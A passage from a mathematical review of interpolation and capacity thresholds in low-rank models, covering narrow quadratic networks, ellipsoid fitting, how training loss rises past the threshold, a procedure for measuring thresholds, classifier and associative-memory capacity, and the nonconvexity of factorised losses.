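Their formula has a simple form if F(u) denotes the integral of x² over the largest fraction u of the semicircle distribution on [−2, 2], counting only positive x. For small noise, their interpolation threshold is

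n/d² = κ* − κ*²/2 + ½(1−κ*)² F(u), with u = (κ−κ*)/(1−κ*).

The first part again counts the free blocks. In the remaining directions, a network of full width can use all positive eigenvalues of a random matrix, but a narrow one can use only the largest m − m* of them. If κ = κ*, it can use none, and the threshold equals the degrees of freedom of the rule. Half of the eigenvalues are positive, so F stops growing at u = 1/2, where κ = (1+κ*)/2. From that width on, the threshold is the one Erba and colleagues found.

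The dimension bound also applies to narrow networks, so a network of width κd can fit almost no set of more than (κ − κ²/2)d² arbitrary labels. The bound covers noisy labels because their distribution has a density. The formula is easiest to test against this bound when the noise is so large that the rule no longer matters, and the predicted threshold is then F(κ)/2.

| κ | Predicted threshold, F(κ)/2 | Dimension bound, κ − κ²/2 | Number of weights divided by d² |
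|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.134 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.223 | 0.219 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

For κ below about 0.26, the prediction exceeds the bound, so it cannot be right. At κ = 0.1, it implies that a network fits 34% more random numbers than it has weights. As κ goes to zero, the selected eigenvalues all approach 2, so the prediction approaches 2κ, twice the number of weights.

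The conflict also occurs when the noise is small. In terms of u, the dimension bound is κ* − κ*²/2 + ½(1−κ*)²(2u − u²), so the prediction exceeds it whenever F(u) > 2u − u². This is the same condition as before, with u in place of κ, and it holds for u below about 0.26. For example, at κ* = 0.5 and κ = 0.55, the predicted threshold is 0.408 and the bound is 0.399.

One might object that the formula concerns the average loss in the limit of large d. A network could miss its labels slightly at every finite d while its average loss still tends to zero. A covering argument rules this out:

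- Let D be the number of degrees of freedom of the network. About (C/ε)^D matrices are enough to come within ε of every matrix of bounded size that the network can represent, for some constant C.
- A given matrix fits n noisy labels with a root-mean-square error of ε with probability at most (C′ε)ⁿ, for another constant C′.
- The probability that any matrix on the list does so is at most a constant to the power n, times εⁿ⁻ᴰ. If n exceeds D by a fixed proportion, this goes to zero for a small enough fixed ε.

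The training loss therefore stays above a positive constant. Restricting the argument to matrices of bounded size is harmless, because the equations of Martin and colleagues predict a finite test error.

Effective degrees of freedom suggest where the excess comes from. Martin and colleagues' general formula again divides the covariance between a noisy copy of S* and an estimate by the noise variance, but the estimate is now the best PSD approximation of rank m. As with the rank-one fit to a noisy 2×2 matrix, this count can exceed the dimension because the noise influences which directions the fit keeps. At full width, the estimate is a projection onto a convex cone. It changes continuously with the noise, and the count no longer exceeds the dimension.

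The formula depends on what Martin and colleagues call the steady-state assumption: late in training, the influence of early steps fades quickly, and the random forces from the finite dataset settle to constant values. Their own stability analysis gave reason for caution, because if the network is too narrow to represent the best PSD matrix, its response to small disturbances grows with d in a few directions. They judged this instability harmless because of the close agreement with simulations, mostly at d = 100.

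The dimension bound contradicts the prediction only for networks that are too narrow in this sense. So for those widths, the steady-state assumption or another step of the derivation must fail, at least near the threshold and with vanishing weight decay. The predictions may still be good approximations elsewhere. A 2% error, as at κ = 0.25, would be hard to see in simulations, but the 41% error at κ = 0.1 should be easy to detect. The simulations shown for noisy labels without weight decay use κ = 0.7 and κ* = 0.5, where the prediction is below the bound in both noise limits.

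Their experiments on recovery give further evidence for the count. From many simulations without noise or weight decay, they conjecture that gradient descent recovers the rule at

n/d² = min(κ − κ²/2, predicted interpolation threshold).

The first term is smaller for widths just above κ*, and they attribute early recovery there to a bias of gradient descent toward S* among many exact fits. Counting dimensions gives a simpler explanation. Each matrix other than S* violates a random noise-free equation with probability one, so more than D such equations rule out every other matrix in a D-dimensional family. Once n exceeds (κ − κ²/2)d², S* is the only exact fit of rank at most κd, so any training run that reaches zero loss has found it.

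### The optimistic sample size

The count κ − κ²/2 depends on the rank of the trained model, but a rule of lower rank has fewer degrees of freedom. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues defined the optimistic sample size of a rule as the smallest Jacobian rank among the parameter settings that represent it. That many samples would be enough if training started right next to the best of these settings.

For a d×d matrix with unrestricted factors and a rule of rank r, the sample size is r(2d−r), the degrees of freedom of the rule. The linearised result Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 does not guarantee that training from a random start will succeed with that few samples.

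The 2023 paper tested this on matrix completion with 4×4 matrices. It used eight target matrices, two of each rank from 1 to 4, showed the model between 1 and 16 entries, and averaged the error over 50 random starts. With small initial weights, the error first reached zero at 7, 12, 15 and 16 entries for ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4, as predicted. With large initial weights, the model needed many more entries. The choice of initial weights mattered less when the model was shown more entries than the optimistic number.

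The match also depends on which entries are in the training set. A rank-one completion is unique only if the observed entries connect all rows and columns, which is true for 4,096 of the 11,440 ways to choose 7 entries of a 4×4 matrix. With any other choice, no training method could identify the matrix.

This limitation gets worse as matrices grow. For a 1,000×1,000 matrix of rank one, the optimistic sample size is 1,999. If 1,999 entries are observed at random positions, about 135 rows contain none of them, so the data do not determine those rows. The quadratic network avoids this problem because every sample carries information about the whole matrix. However, the minimum-norm fit of a very narrow rule still needs about three times as many samples as the rule has degrees of freedom.

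## How the training loss rises past the threshold

Past the interpolation threshold, the smallest training loss a model can reach is positive, but just past it the loss may be too small for an experiment to distinguish from zero. How fast the loss grows depends on both the labels and the model, and this determines how precisely anyone can measure the threshold.

### Linear regression on pure noise

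Suppose that the n labels are pure noise with mean zero and variance σ², and that a linear model with p features fits them by least squares. The loss is zero for n ≤ p. For n > p, rotate the axes of the space of label vectors so that the first p of them span the subspace of possible outputs Xβ. The noise still has variance σ² along every axis. The best fit matches the first p coordinates of the label vector exactly and can do nothing about the other n − p, so the expected sum of squared errors is σ²(n − p). Dividing by n gives the expected training loss:

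σ²(1 − p/n).

With p = 100 features, the expected training loss σ²(1 − p/n) is 0 at n = 100 samples, about 0.01σ² at 101, 0.09σ² at 110 and 0.5σ² at 200. Its slope jumps from 0 to σ²/p at n = p, which creates a kink that is equally sharp for small and large models when the loss is plotted against n/p. The formula also holds if the labels are a linear rule plus noise, because the rule's outputs lie in the span of the features and the fit reproduces them exactly.

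### The ellipsoid error rises more gently

The ellipsoid problem has no noisy labels, so Koehler and Sohn measure the error differently. They minimize the average squared deviation of x_iᵀSx_i/√d from a common level, over both the level and all PSD matrices S with trace d. Fixing the trace rules out the useless solution S = 0. The sphere S = I has an error of 2 by this measure.

As d grows, the smallest error approaches a limit that depends only on n/d² and the inputs' fourth moment. For Gaussian inputs the limit is zero up to n/d² = 1/4, and just above that it is

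(9π²/4)(n/d² − 1/4)² ≈ 22.2 (n/d² − 1/4)².

Both the error and its slope are zero at the threshold, and only the second derivative jumps. The quadratic approximation is accurate only close to the threshold. At n/d² = 0.26 it gives 0.0022 and the full formula gives 0.0021, but at 0.30 they give 0.056 and 0.041. For d = 100, a ratio of 0.30 means 3,000 points, 500 too many for an exact fit. Even so, the best ellipsoid's outputs typically differ from their common level of about 100 by only 2, compared with 14 for the sphere.

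Gordon's inequality, which gave the location of the threshold, also explains why the training loss grows quadratically past it. When the measurements have unit variance, the shortest output vector that a PSD matrix of unit length can produce has length about √n − d/2. Just above the threshold this is about (n − d²/4)/d, so its square grows quadratically with the excess n − d²/4. The constant depends on the size of S. At the threshold, the average squared eigenvalue of S is 9π²/32 ≈ 2.78. Restoring the measurements' variance of 2/d multiplies this by 8, which gives 22.2.

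The same calculation for linear regression with standard Gaussian features shows where the kink comes from. If the weight vector β has length b, the shortest possible vector of errors has length about

√n·√(σ² + b²) − b√p.

For any fixed b, this again produces a quadratic rise that starts at some n below p. But in linear regression b is free, and its best value satisfies b² = σ²p/(n − p), which grows without limit as n falls to p. Longer weight vectors move the start of the rise closer to p and make the parabola steeper, until it becomes a kink at n = p. Substituting the best b gives an error vector of length σ√(n − p), which matches the exact result. The ellipsoid problem has no kink because the trace condition keeps S from growing.

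### Quadratic networks with noisy labels

Positivity alone leaves the same kink in the training loss as in linear regression, but at half the number of degrees of freedom. In a wide centred quadratic network with purely random labels, S can be arbitrarily large, so the linear-regression calculation applies with d/2 in place of √p. The loss is then σ²(1 − d²/(4n)), as the formula of Erba and colleagues also gives when the rule is zero.

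Labels from a rule plus noise behave differently. Beyond the threshold, the loss formulas of Erba and colleagues and Martin and colleagues agree for wide networks and can be rearranged as

training loss = E_new · (1 − k/n)²,

where E_new is the average squared error on new noisy samples, and k is the effective degrees of freedom of estimating the rule's matrix from a noisy copy. At the threshold k = n. If E_new is finite there, the loss starts to rise quadratically. In linear regression E_new is about σ²n/(n − p), which diverges at the threshold and cancels one of the two factors, leaving a linear rise.

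When a rule contributes to the labels, E_new stays finite. A fit has the form S* + M, where S* is the rule's matrix and M fits the noise. If M is very large compared with S*, then S* + M can be PSD only if M is nearly PSD, and PSD matrices can fit only about d²/4 random labels. The threshold for a rule is higher than d²/4, so a very large M cannot fit the noise near the threshold.

The table compares four cases calculated from these formulas. In the fourth column the rule is S* = I, and the noise variance is half the variance of the noise-free labels, which puts the threshold at 0.345. The last column is for a network that has both positive and negative output weights and can represent any symmetric matrix.

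| n/d² | Ellipsoid, as a share of the sphere's error | Random labels, as a share of their variance | Rule plus noise, as a share of the noise variance | Any symmetric matrix, as a share of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With enough data, the PSD constraint no longer affects the loss in two of these cases. For the noisy rule, the best unrestricted fit is already PSD from n = 1.5d² on, so the loss is exactly the linear-regression value with p = d²/2. The same is true for the ellipsoid from n = 2.5d² on. With random labels, the constraint always affects the loss because the best unrestricted fit always has negative eigenvalues.

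Martin and colleagues checked the predicted curve by training a network with gradient descent and no weight decay. The network had width 0.7d, the rule had width 0.5d, and the noise variance was 0.5. They plotted the final training loss against n/d² for three sizes of initial weights, averaging over 20 runs. For all three sizes, the loss stayed at zero up to the predicted threshold and then followed the predicted curve. Below the threshold, the average squared distance between the network's outputs and the noise-free labels equaled the noise variance, as it must if the network reproduces every noisy label. Above the threshold, that distance fell as the training loss rose.

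### Weight decay blurs the corner

With weight decay, training minimises the squared errors plus λ times the sum of squared weights. The training loss is positive at every sample size because allowing some error makes the weights smaller. Erba and colleagues plotted this loss for a noisy rule at several values of λ, and the corner appeared only in the limit λ → 0.

Random labels with variance 1 show how strong the effect is. For a network of width d, their formula gives the following average squared errors on the training labels, with the penalty itself left out:

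| n/d² | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

At λ = 0.1, the error shows no distinct change at 0.25. Comparing two values of λ is more informative. Reducing λ tenfold cuts the error by a factor of about 40 at 0.20 and 5 at 0.25, but by only a quarter at 0.30. The error comes from the penalty if it keeps shrinking towards zero as λ shrinks, and from the labels if it levels off.

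Weight decay leaves a positive loss even when the labels contain no noise and the network can represent the rule. For unlimited data, Martin and colleagues derive that the trained matrix is the rule's matrix with λ subtracted from each eigenvalue and any negative results set to zero. The remaining loss depends only on λ and the rule, not on a threshold.

### What a finite experiment sees

In linear regression the threshold is exactly n = p at any size, but in quadratic networks and ellipsoid fitting it depends on the random inputs. The Gaussian calculation compares √n with ‖Z₊‖, the length of the positive part of a random symmetric matrix. This length is about d/2, and its variation between draws is of order 1 whatever d is, because moving Z by a distance of 1 changes ‖Z₊‖ by at most 1. The corresponding n is about ‖Z₊‖², so its variation is of order d. Relative to the threshold d²/4, that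 is of order 4/d, or roughly 10% for d = 40 and 4% for d = 100. Within this window some datasets have an exact fit and others don't, so the training loss averaged over many datasets is slightly positive even below d²/4, which smooths the corner in the loss curve.

A small systematic shift also arises because the statistical dimension of the PSD cone is d(d+1)/4, not d²/4. For d = 40, this gives 410 instead of 400.

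Koehler and Sohn ran their experiments at d = 40. They drew the coordinates from mixtures of two Gaussians, with the fourth moment set to one of 12 values from 1.05 to 30, and ran eight trials at each value. Each trial added points to a single dataset and used binary search to find the largest number of points an ellipsoid could fit. Binary search works because an extra point can only remove fits. At each n they solved a semidefinite program that imposed the n equations exactly and maximized the smallest eigenvalue of S. They counted a fit as existing if that eigenvalue was non-negative to within 10⁻⁵. In a second experiment at the same d, they computed the smallest squared error at each point on a grid of sample sizes and fourth moments, averaged it over three trials, and compared it with the limiting formula. Both experiments show the same phase diagram.

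Testing for an eigenvalue is safer than testing for a small loss, because when the loss rises quadratically, the measured threshold is sensitive to the tolerance. If an experimenter counts any loss below 1% of the noise variance as zero, the measured threshold moves from 0.250 to 0.2525 with random labels, an error of 1%, and from 0.345 to 0.375 with the noisy rule from the table, an error of 9%. For the ellipsoid, a tolerance of 1% of the sphere's error gives 0.283 instead of 0.25.

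In the ellipsoid problem, the errors of the best approximate fit can be used to prove that no exact fit exists. These errors r_i sum to zero because the common level c is free. Koehler and Sohn show that whenever the minimum loss is positive, the matrix Σ r_i x_i x_iᵀ has only positive eigenvalues. If some ellipsoid S did fit exactly, with x_iᵀSx_i = c at every point, then Σ r_i x_iᵀSx_i would equal c Σ r_i = 0. But this sum is also the inner product of S with that matrix, so it must be positive. One eigenvalue computation can therefore separate a tiny positive loss from a solver's rounding error.

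Stopping too early makes the threshold look too low, the opposite effect to a loose tolerance, because it leaves a positive loss on datasets that the model could have fitted. Convergence can be slow. Martin and colleagues analyse simplified training dynamics with weight decay, in the limit of large d. The squared distance between the current matrix and the final one falls as 1/t³ if the network is wide enough to represent the best PSD matrix, but only as 1/t if it is too narrow. Cutting the remaining squared distance by a factor of 1,000 therefore takes 10 times as long for the wide network and 1,000 times as long for the narrow one. Some directions converge slowly because the eigenvalues that training keeps lie right next to those it discards. At finite d the approach eventually becomes exponential, but typically at a rate of order 1/d, so larger models need longer runs. Erba and colleagues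 used 10,000 steps of gradient descent in their noise-free experiments. For the noisy ones they switched to L-BFGS, a method that also estimates the curvature of the loss, because it converged better.

Results at a single model size can also mislead in a way that better training would not fix. A few unusual samples can rule out an exact fit while hardly changing the average error, as the occasional zero inputs do in the ellipsoid problem. In a variant that Koehler and Sohn construct, a fraction 1/d of the measurement matrices are I/d or −I/d, and the smallest average error is about 1/d. At d = 100, the loss is about 0.01 at any n/d² below 1/4, which looks like a nearly perfect fit. Only a comparison across sizes would show that the loss shrinks as d grows but is not zero at any d.

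### Measuring a threshold

These effects suggest the following procedure for a low-rank model with D degrees of freedom.

1. Choose at least three model sizes of the same shape, for example d = 50, 100 and 200 with the rank a fixed fraction of d. For each, compute the rank of the Jacobian at random factors to check that the inputs do not lower the count.
2. Draw random inputs and independent Gaussian labels with mean zero and variance σ². Random labels contain no rule that could raise the threshold, and in the solved cases they produce a kink, which is easier to locate than a quadratic rise. Repeat with several datasets.
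3. Sweep n from about D/4 to 2D by adding samples to the same dataset. The smallest possible sum of squared errors can then never fall as n grows, so any drop in the measured sum means that an earlier run had not converged.
4. Train without weight decay from several random starts, keep the lowest loss, and continue until doubling the training time no longer changes it. The result is an upper bound on the smallest possible loss, so an optimiser that stops early can only make the threshold look lower than it is.
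5. Plot the average loss divided by σ² against n/D, with all sizes on the same axes. Where the count is exact, the corner is at 1. For a centred quadratic network of width d or more, it is at 1/2. In either case it should sharpen as d grows, and a corner that moves steadily with d points to a wrong count or to incomplete training.

Extrapolating the loss to zero is a better way to estimate the threshold than looking for the first non-zero loss. For linear regression and wide quadratic networks, the sum of squared errors on random labels grows linearly in n above the threshold, with slope σ², so a line through points well above the threshold crosses zero at the threshold. This method doesn't need points near the threshold, where finite size and tolerance matter most.

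No such straight line is known for narrow networks. Martin and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with recovery thresholds, because the test error in their simulations never reached exactly zero. They located the point where the derivative of the log error dipped lowest, and took the width of the dip at half its depth as the uncertainty. If the training loss grows as a power θ of the distance from the threshold n_c, dividing the loss by its slope gives (n − n_c)/θ near the threshold. This is a straight line that reaches zero at n_c, with gradient 1 for a kink (θ = 1) and 1/2 for a quadratic rise (θ = 2).

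## Classification and recall: fitting inequalities instead of equations

The thresholds so far assume that a model must reproduce each label as a number, but many models only have to choose between options. A spam filter must put an email on the right side of a boundary, and a language model that recalls a capital city must score the right word above every other word. Each training sample then imposes inequalities on the weights instead of an equation. An equation lowers the dimension of the set of weights that fit the data by one. An inequality removes part of the set without changing its dimension, so a model can usually satisfy more inequalities than it has degrees of freedom.

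### Two labels per weight

A linear classifier with d weights w predicts the class of an input x from the sign of w·x. If the labels y_i are +1 or −1, it fits sample i when y_i(w·x_i) > 0. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that for large d, such a classifier can almost certainly fit random labels on n samples if n is noticeably below 2d, and almost certainly can't if n is noticeably above it. In regression, the same d weights can fit only d arbitrary labels.

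Cover's proof counts the labellings that the classifier can produce:

1. Each input x_i defines a hyperplane in the space of weights, made up of all w with w·x_i = 0. Crossing it flips the sign of output i. The n hyperplanes cut the space into regions, and each region produces a different labelling. Let C(n, d) be the number of regions.
2. Adding another input adds a hyperplane, which splits every region it passes through into two. This hyperplane is a space of dimension d − 1, and the n older hyperplanes cut it into C(n, d−1) pieces, one for each region it splits. So C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1).
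3. One input allows two labellings. Applying the recursion from there gives

C(n, d) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} (n−1 choose k).

4. There are 2ⁿ labellings in total. The fraction that the classifier can produce is therefore the probability of at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

A linear classifier without a bias term can fit every binary labeling of n inputs in d dimensions when n ≤ d, and exactly half of the labelings when n = 2d. For d = 100, it can fit about 93% of them at 180 samples and 9% at 220. The only assumption about the inputs is that any d of them are linearly independent.

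Statistical dimension gives the same threshold. If we flip the signs of the inputs with label −1, every output has to be positive. The possible output vectors form a d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space, and this subspace must pass through the cone of vectors with only positive entries. The cone has statistical dimension n/2, half that of the whole space. The subspace almost certainly passes through it if the codimension n − d is noticeably below n/2, which means n is noticeably below 2d.

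This calculation extends to the centred quadratic network. In the Gaussian model, the PSD cone, which has statistical dimension d²/4, replaces the d-dimensional weight space. A network of width d or more can therefore fit about d²/2 random binary labels, compared with about d²/4 random real-valued labels.

### Hinge loss and squared loss

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), is zero once the output f(x) has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Zero hinge loss on every sample is possible exactly when some w classifies every sample correctly, because multiplying that w by a large enough number makes every hinge loss zero. The logistic and cross-entropy losses common in neural networks only approach zero as the weights grow. The squared loss is zero only when the output equals the label, so the threshold is n = d again. It penalises an output of 3 for the label 1 as heavily as an output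 of −1.

Farné and colleagues calculate both thresholds for a linear model when a fraction ε of the labels is random and the rest follow the sign of a fixed linear function. For the squared loss, the threshold is n = d whatever ε > 0 is. For the hinge loss, the threshold a = n/d solves

1 = a · [1/2 − ((1−ε)/π) · arctan(a(1−ε)/π)].

| Share of random labels, ε | Squared loss, n/d | Hinge loss, n/d |
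|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.8 |
| 1% | 1 | 8.5 |

The hinge threshold rises because the model can represent the rule, so only the random labels prevent a fit. As ε goes to zero, the threshold grows only as the cube root of 1/ε, so even a few random labels keep it fairly low. The rule doesn't help under the squared loss, because its labels are +1 and −1 and no linear function of Gaussian inputs takes only those two values.

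The choice of loss also affects how many training samples are misclassified. With random labels and n between d and 2d, a classifier that fits every label almost certainly exists, but minimising the squared loss doesn't produce one. The least-squares fit misclassifies about 8% of the training samples at n = 1.5d and 16% at n = 2d, according to the formulas of Farné and colleagues.

### The price of a margin

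A classifier may have to get the sign right by a certain amount, the margin. Scaling up the weights would meet any margin, so the requirement is meaningful only if the length of w is fixed. Suppose that w has length 1, the inputs are standard Gaussian, and every sample must satisfy y_i(w·x_i) ≥ t. Elizabeth Gardner calculated in 1988 how the set of suitable weights shrinks as samples accumulate, and found that it vanishes at

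n/d = 1/E[max(t + Z, 0)²] = 1/[(1 + t²)Φ(t) + tφ(t)],

where Z is a standard Gaussian number, φ its density and Φ its distribution function.

The expectation comes from comparing lengths, as in Gordon's inequality. For a fixed w, each output misses its margin by max(t + Z, 0), so the vector of n shortfalls has squared length of about n·E[max(t + Z, 0)²]. Choosing w after seeing the data can remove a squared length of about d, and the threshold is the n at which the two are equal. At t = 0 the expectation is 1/2, which gives Cover's 2d. The threshold drops to 0.52d at t = 1 and is close to d/t² for large t.

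### Recalling one of many targets

In Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, the task is to store p associations in a d×d matrix W. Each association pairs an input vector e_i with a target vector u_i, for example a city with its country. All of these vectors are random Gaussian. The score of target j for input i is u_jᵀWe_i, and W stores the associations if every input gives its own target the highest score:

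u_iᵀWe_i > u_jᵀWe_i for all j ≠ i.

Each score is a linear measurement of W, so this is matrix sensing with p(p−1) inequalities in place of equations. For large d, the largest number of associations that W can store satisfies

p log p = d²/2,

where log is the natural logarithm.

The logarithm appears because choosing among p targets is harder than choosing between two classes. A matrix fixed in advance gives input i the right target with probability 1/p. If the inputs were independent, it would get all of them right with probability p⁻ᵖ = e^(−p log p). Since the matrix has d² free entries, this suggests that p log p should be proportional to d² at the threshold.

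The constant in the capacity comes from Gardner's formula. Scale W so that the scores of the wrong targets have standard deviation 1. The largest of these p − 1 scores is about √(2 log p), and the right target's score must exceed that. Storing the associations is then like training a linear classifier with d² weights and margin t = √(2 log p). When the margin is this large, the classifier's capacity is d²/t² = d²/(2 log p).

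For d = 100 this gives about 750 associations. If W had to reproduce the target vectors exactly, it could store only 100, because any 101 input vectors in 100 dimensions are linearly dependent, so the outputs for 100 of them determine the output for the last. The formula underestimates capacity at practical sizes. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices that stored more than it predicts, and they attribute the gap to corrections of relative size about 1/log p, which shrink very slowly as p grows. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) conjecture a more precise version, d² = 2p log p − 3p log log p, which gives about 1,200 associations for d = 100.

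Barnfield and colleagues also study a weaker requirement, under which the right target's score must beat the average of the top fraction r of its competitors. This guarantees the right target a place in the top fraction r of the ranking. The average of the top fraction r of Gaussian scores is a fixed number t_r, so the margin no longer grows with p and the logarithm disappears. Their threshold for p/d² is exactly Gardner's formula at t = t_r:

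| Guaranteed place of the right target | Margin t_r | Threshold p/d² |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.12 |

Below these thresholds the average loss can go to zero, which allows a vanishing fraction of the inputs to fail.

### Proof of the full-rank capacity

Barnfield and colleagues prove that d² = 2p log p is the exact threshold for a full-rank W, to leading order.

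The proof that W can store the associations when d² is larger than this starts from the simplest memory, the sum C = Σ u_i e_iᵀ, known as the Hebbian rule. When the vectors have length about 1, each right target scores about 1, and the wrong targets' scores have standard deviation √p/d. If d² > 2p log p, the largest wrong score for a typical input is below 1. But the right target's score also fluctuates by √p/d, so for some of the p inputs a wrong target will outscore the right one unless d² > 8p log p.

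The proof reserves a small share of the coordinates, about 1/(log p)^(1/8) of them, and builds the Hebbian matrix on the rest. For each input whose margin is too small, it adds a rank-one correction in the reserved coordinates, weighted by the size of the shortfall. Only a vanishing fraction of the inputs need a correction, so the corrections hardly change the other scores.

In the other direction, Barnfield and colleagues show that no W satisfies all the inequalities when d² is below 2p log p. Each inequality has the form ⟨A, W⟩ > 0 with A = (u_i − u_j)e_iᵀ. Suppose that some combination of the matrices A, with non-negative weights that are not all zero, adds up to the zero matrix. Any W that satisfied every inequality would have a positive inner product with this sum, which is impossible. To construct such a combination, they choose positive weights for which the sum nearly cancels, then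 adjust them slightly so that it cancels exactly.

### Why low rank costs less than its share of the count

Now restrict W to rank m = κd. By the count r(d1+d2−r), matrices of rank κd have a fraction 2κ − κ² of the degrees of freedom of a full matrix. If capacity were proportional to degrees of freedom, p log p/d² would be half of this fraction. The actual capacity is

p log p = s·d²/2,

where s is the share of a random Gaussian matrix's sum of squared singular values that comes from its m largest ones. For large d, these singular values follow the quarter-circle density √(4−σ²)/π between 0 and 2.

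| Rank of W | Share of degrees of freedom | Proportional estimate of p log p/d² | Share s | Capacity p log p/d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d/10 | 0.19 | 0.095 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| d/4 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| d/2 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| d | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

(Giorlandino and colleagues print 0.46 for rank d/2 beside one of their plots, but their formula gives 0.447.)

Halving the rank of a full matrix removes a quarter of its degrees of freedom but only about a tenth of its capacity. To see why, suppose we keep only the m largest singular values of the Hebbian matrix C. This lowers the average score of the right targets from 1 to s, and the variance of the wrong targets' scores from p/d² to s·p/d². The right target still has the highest score if s > √(2 log p · s·p/d²), which simplifies to p log p < s·d²/2. The truncation removes the directions that contribute least to the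 right scores, along with some of the noise.

A short calculation shows why no other matrix of rank m should do better. Fix the sum of squared entries of W at 1.

1. The scores of the right targets add up to Σ u_iᵀWe_i = ⟨C, W⟩. For W of rank m, this is at most the length of the best rank-m approximation of C, which is about √(s·p).
2. Each wrong score has standard deviation 1/d, so the largest one for each input is about √(2 log p)/d. Over all p inputs, these maxima add up to p√(2 log p)/d.
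3. If every right target wins, the first total must exceed the second, which again gives p log p < s·d²/2.

To make this calculation rigorous, the second step must hold for all matrices of rank m at once. Giorlandino and colleagues prove this for a modified version of the task, the decoupled problem, in which each input has its own independent set of wrong targets. The capacity formula is therefore a theorem for the decoupled problem at every rank proportional to d. In the original problem, all inputs share the same targets, so the maxima for different inputs are not independent and the proof of the second step fails.

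For the original problem, they prove only that a matrix of rank m can store the associations below the formula's threshold, using the truncated Hebbian matrix and the same kind of repair. The certificate of Barnfield and colleagues can't show that storage is impossible between that threshold and p log p = d²/2, because it rules out matrices of every rank at once and so works only above d²/2. At rank d/4, nobody has proved whether the original problem has solutions when p log p/d² lies between 0.31 and 0.50.

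The simulations suggest that the original problem and its decoupled version have the same capacity for large d. Giorlandino and colleagues trained both versions at ranks d/4, d/2 and d, and the accuracy dropped at indistinguishable loads. The singular values of the trained matrices also matched. The decoupled version has to store p² target vectors, which limited these comparisons to d = 150, where finite-size corrections are still large. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the capacities are equal than for their exact value. The equivalence also holds only when the rank grows with d.

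The capacity of narrow matrices exceeds the proportional estimate because the directions of a low-rank fit depend on the data, which is also why the effective degrees of freedom of such a fit exceed its dimension. For narrow quadratic networks with noisy real-valued labels, a prediction of this form had to be wrong because it implied more exact equations than degrees of freedom. That conflict does not arise here, since at rank d/10 the matrix has 0.19d² degrees of freedom, while p is only about 0.16d²/log p.

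### Small margins and large weights

The number of binary labels a low-rank model can fit stays within a constant factor of its parameter count, even with arbitrarily large weights and arbitrarily small margins. The model's outputs are polynomials of degree 2 in the entries of its factors, and by a theorem of Hugh Warren, n polynomials of degree k in P variables can produce at most (4ekn/P)ᴾ sign patterns. For k = 2, this is less than 2ⁿ once n exceeds about 7.3P, so a low-rank model cannot fit most random labellings beyond that point.

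The constant of 2 from the linear classifier doesn't carry over to every model. Stojnic (2024), in *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis*, studies networks in which each hidden unit receives its own part of the input. With linear units, these networks can fit at most 2 random binary labels per weight, while the best upper bounds for squared units are about 4.07 with two hidden units and 3.66 with four.

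For other nonlinear models, the number of weights may set no limit at all. The model sin(θx) can come close to almost any set of labels without fitting them exactly, and for classification coming close is enough. Take the inputs x_i = 2⁻ⁱ for i = 1, …, n and set

θ = π(1 + Σ 2ⁱ), summing over the samples labelled −1.

The sign of sin(θx_i) then matches the i-th label for every i, so one weight can fit any number of labels. But with n labels, θ can reach about π·2ⁿ⁺¹, and some outputs can be as small as about π·2⁻ⁿ in magnitude.

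The same thing can happen in neural networks, as Montanari and Zhong (2022) explain in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*. A two-layer network with a suitable sawtooth-like activation function needs only a fixed number of hidden units to fit any number of generic samples to any chosen accuracy. They show that limits on the weights and the margin bring the count back. Suppose that a network has N hidden units and d inputs, that each unit's input weights have length at most L, and that its output weights have a root-mean-square size of at most L. If such a network fits clearly more than half of n random binary labels with margin δ, then

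n ≤ constant · N·d · log(L·d/δ).

The proof is a covering argument like the one for narrow quadratic networks. It uses a grid of about (L·d/δ)^(constant·N·d) weight settings, fine enough that rounding a network's weights to the nearest setting changes its outputs by less than the margin. The probability that a network fixed in advance gets clearly more than half of n random labels right shrinks exponentially in n. Some network on the grid can therefore succeed only if n is at most proportional to the logarithm of the grid's size.

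The bound also covers regression on labels of ±1, since an exact fit has margin 1. In the other direction, Montanari and Zhong prove that a linearised two-layer network with N·d weights can fit n arbitrary real labels exactly if N·d exceeds n by a factor of some power of log(N·d). So for weights of moderate size, the parameter count determines the threshold up to logarithmic factors. Raising the upper bound on n tenfold without adding parameters would require raising L·d/δ to the tenth power.

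## Whether gradient descent reaches zero loss

Gradient descent may not find an exact fit even when one exists. It starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. It stops where the gradient is zero, which can happen at a positive loss.

### Why the factorised loss is not convex

In matrix sensing, each output ⟨A_i, M⟩ is linear in M, so the squared loss is convex in M and every local minimum is a global minimum. If M could be any matrix, gradient descent with a small enough step size would converge to the best fit.

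Writing M as a product makes the loss nonconvex. In a quadratic network, W and −W give the same matrix S = WᵀW and therefore the same loss, but the loss is usually higher at their midpoint, the zero matrix. A convex function is never higher between two points of equal value than at those points. A simple example is fitting the label 1 with a product of two numbers, uv. The loss (uv − 1)² is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and 1 at the origin. The gradient is also zero at the origin, so gradient descent that starts there never moves.

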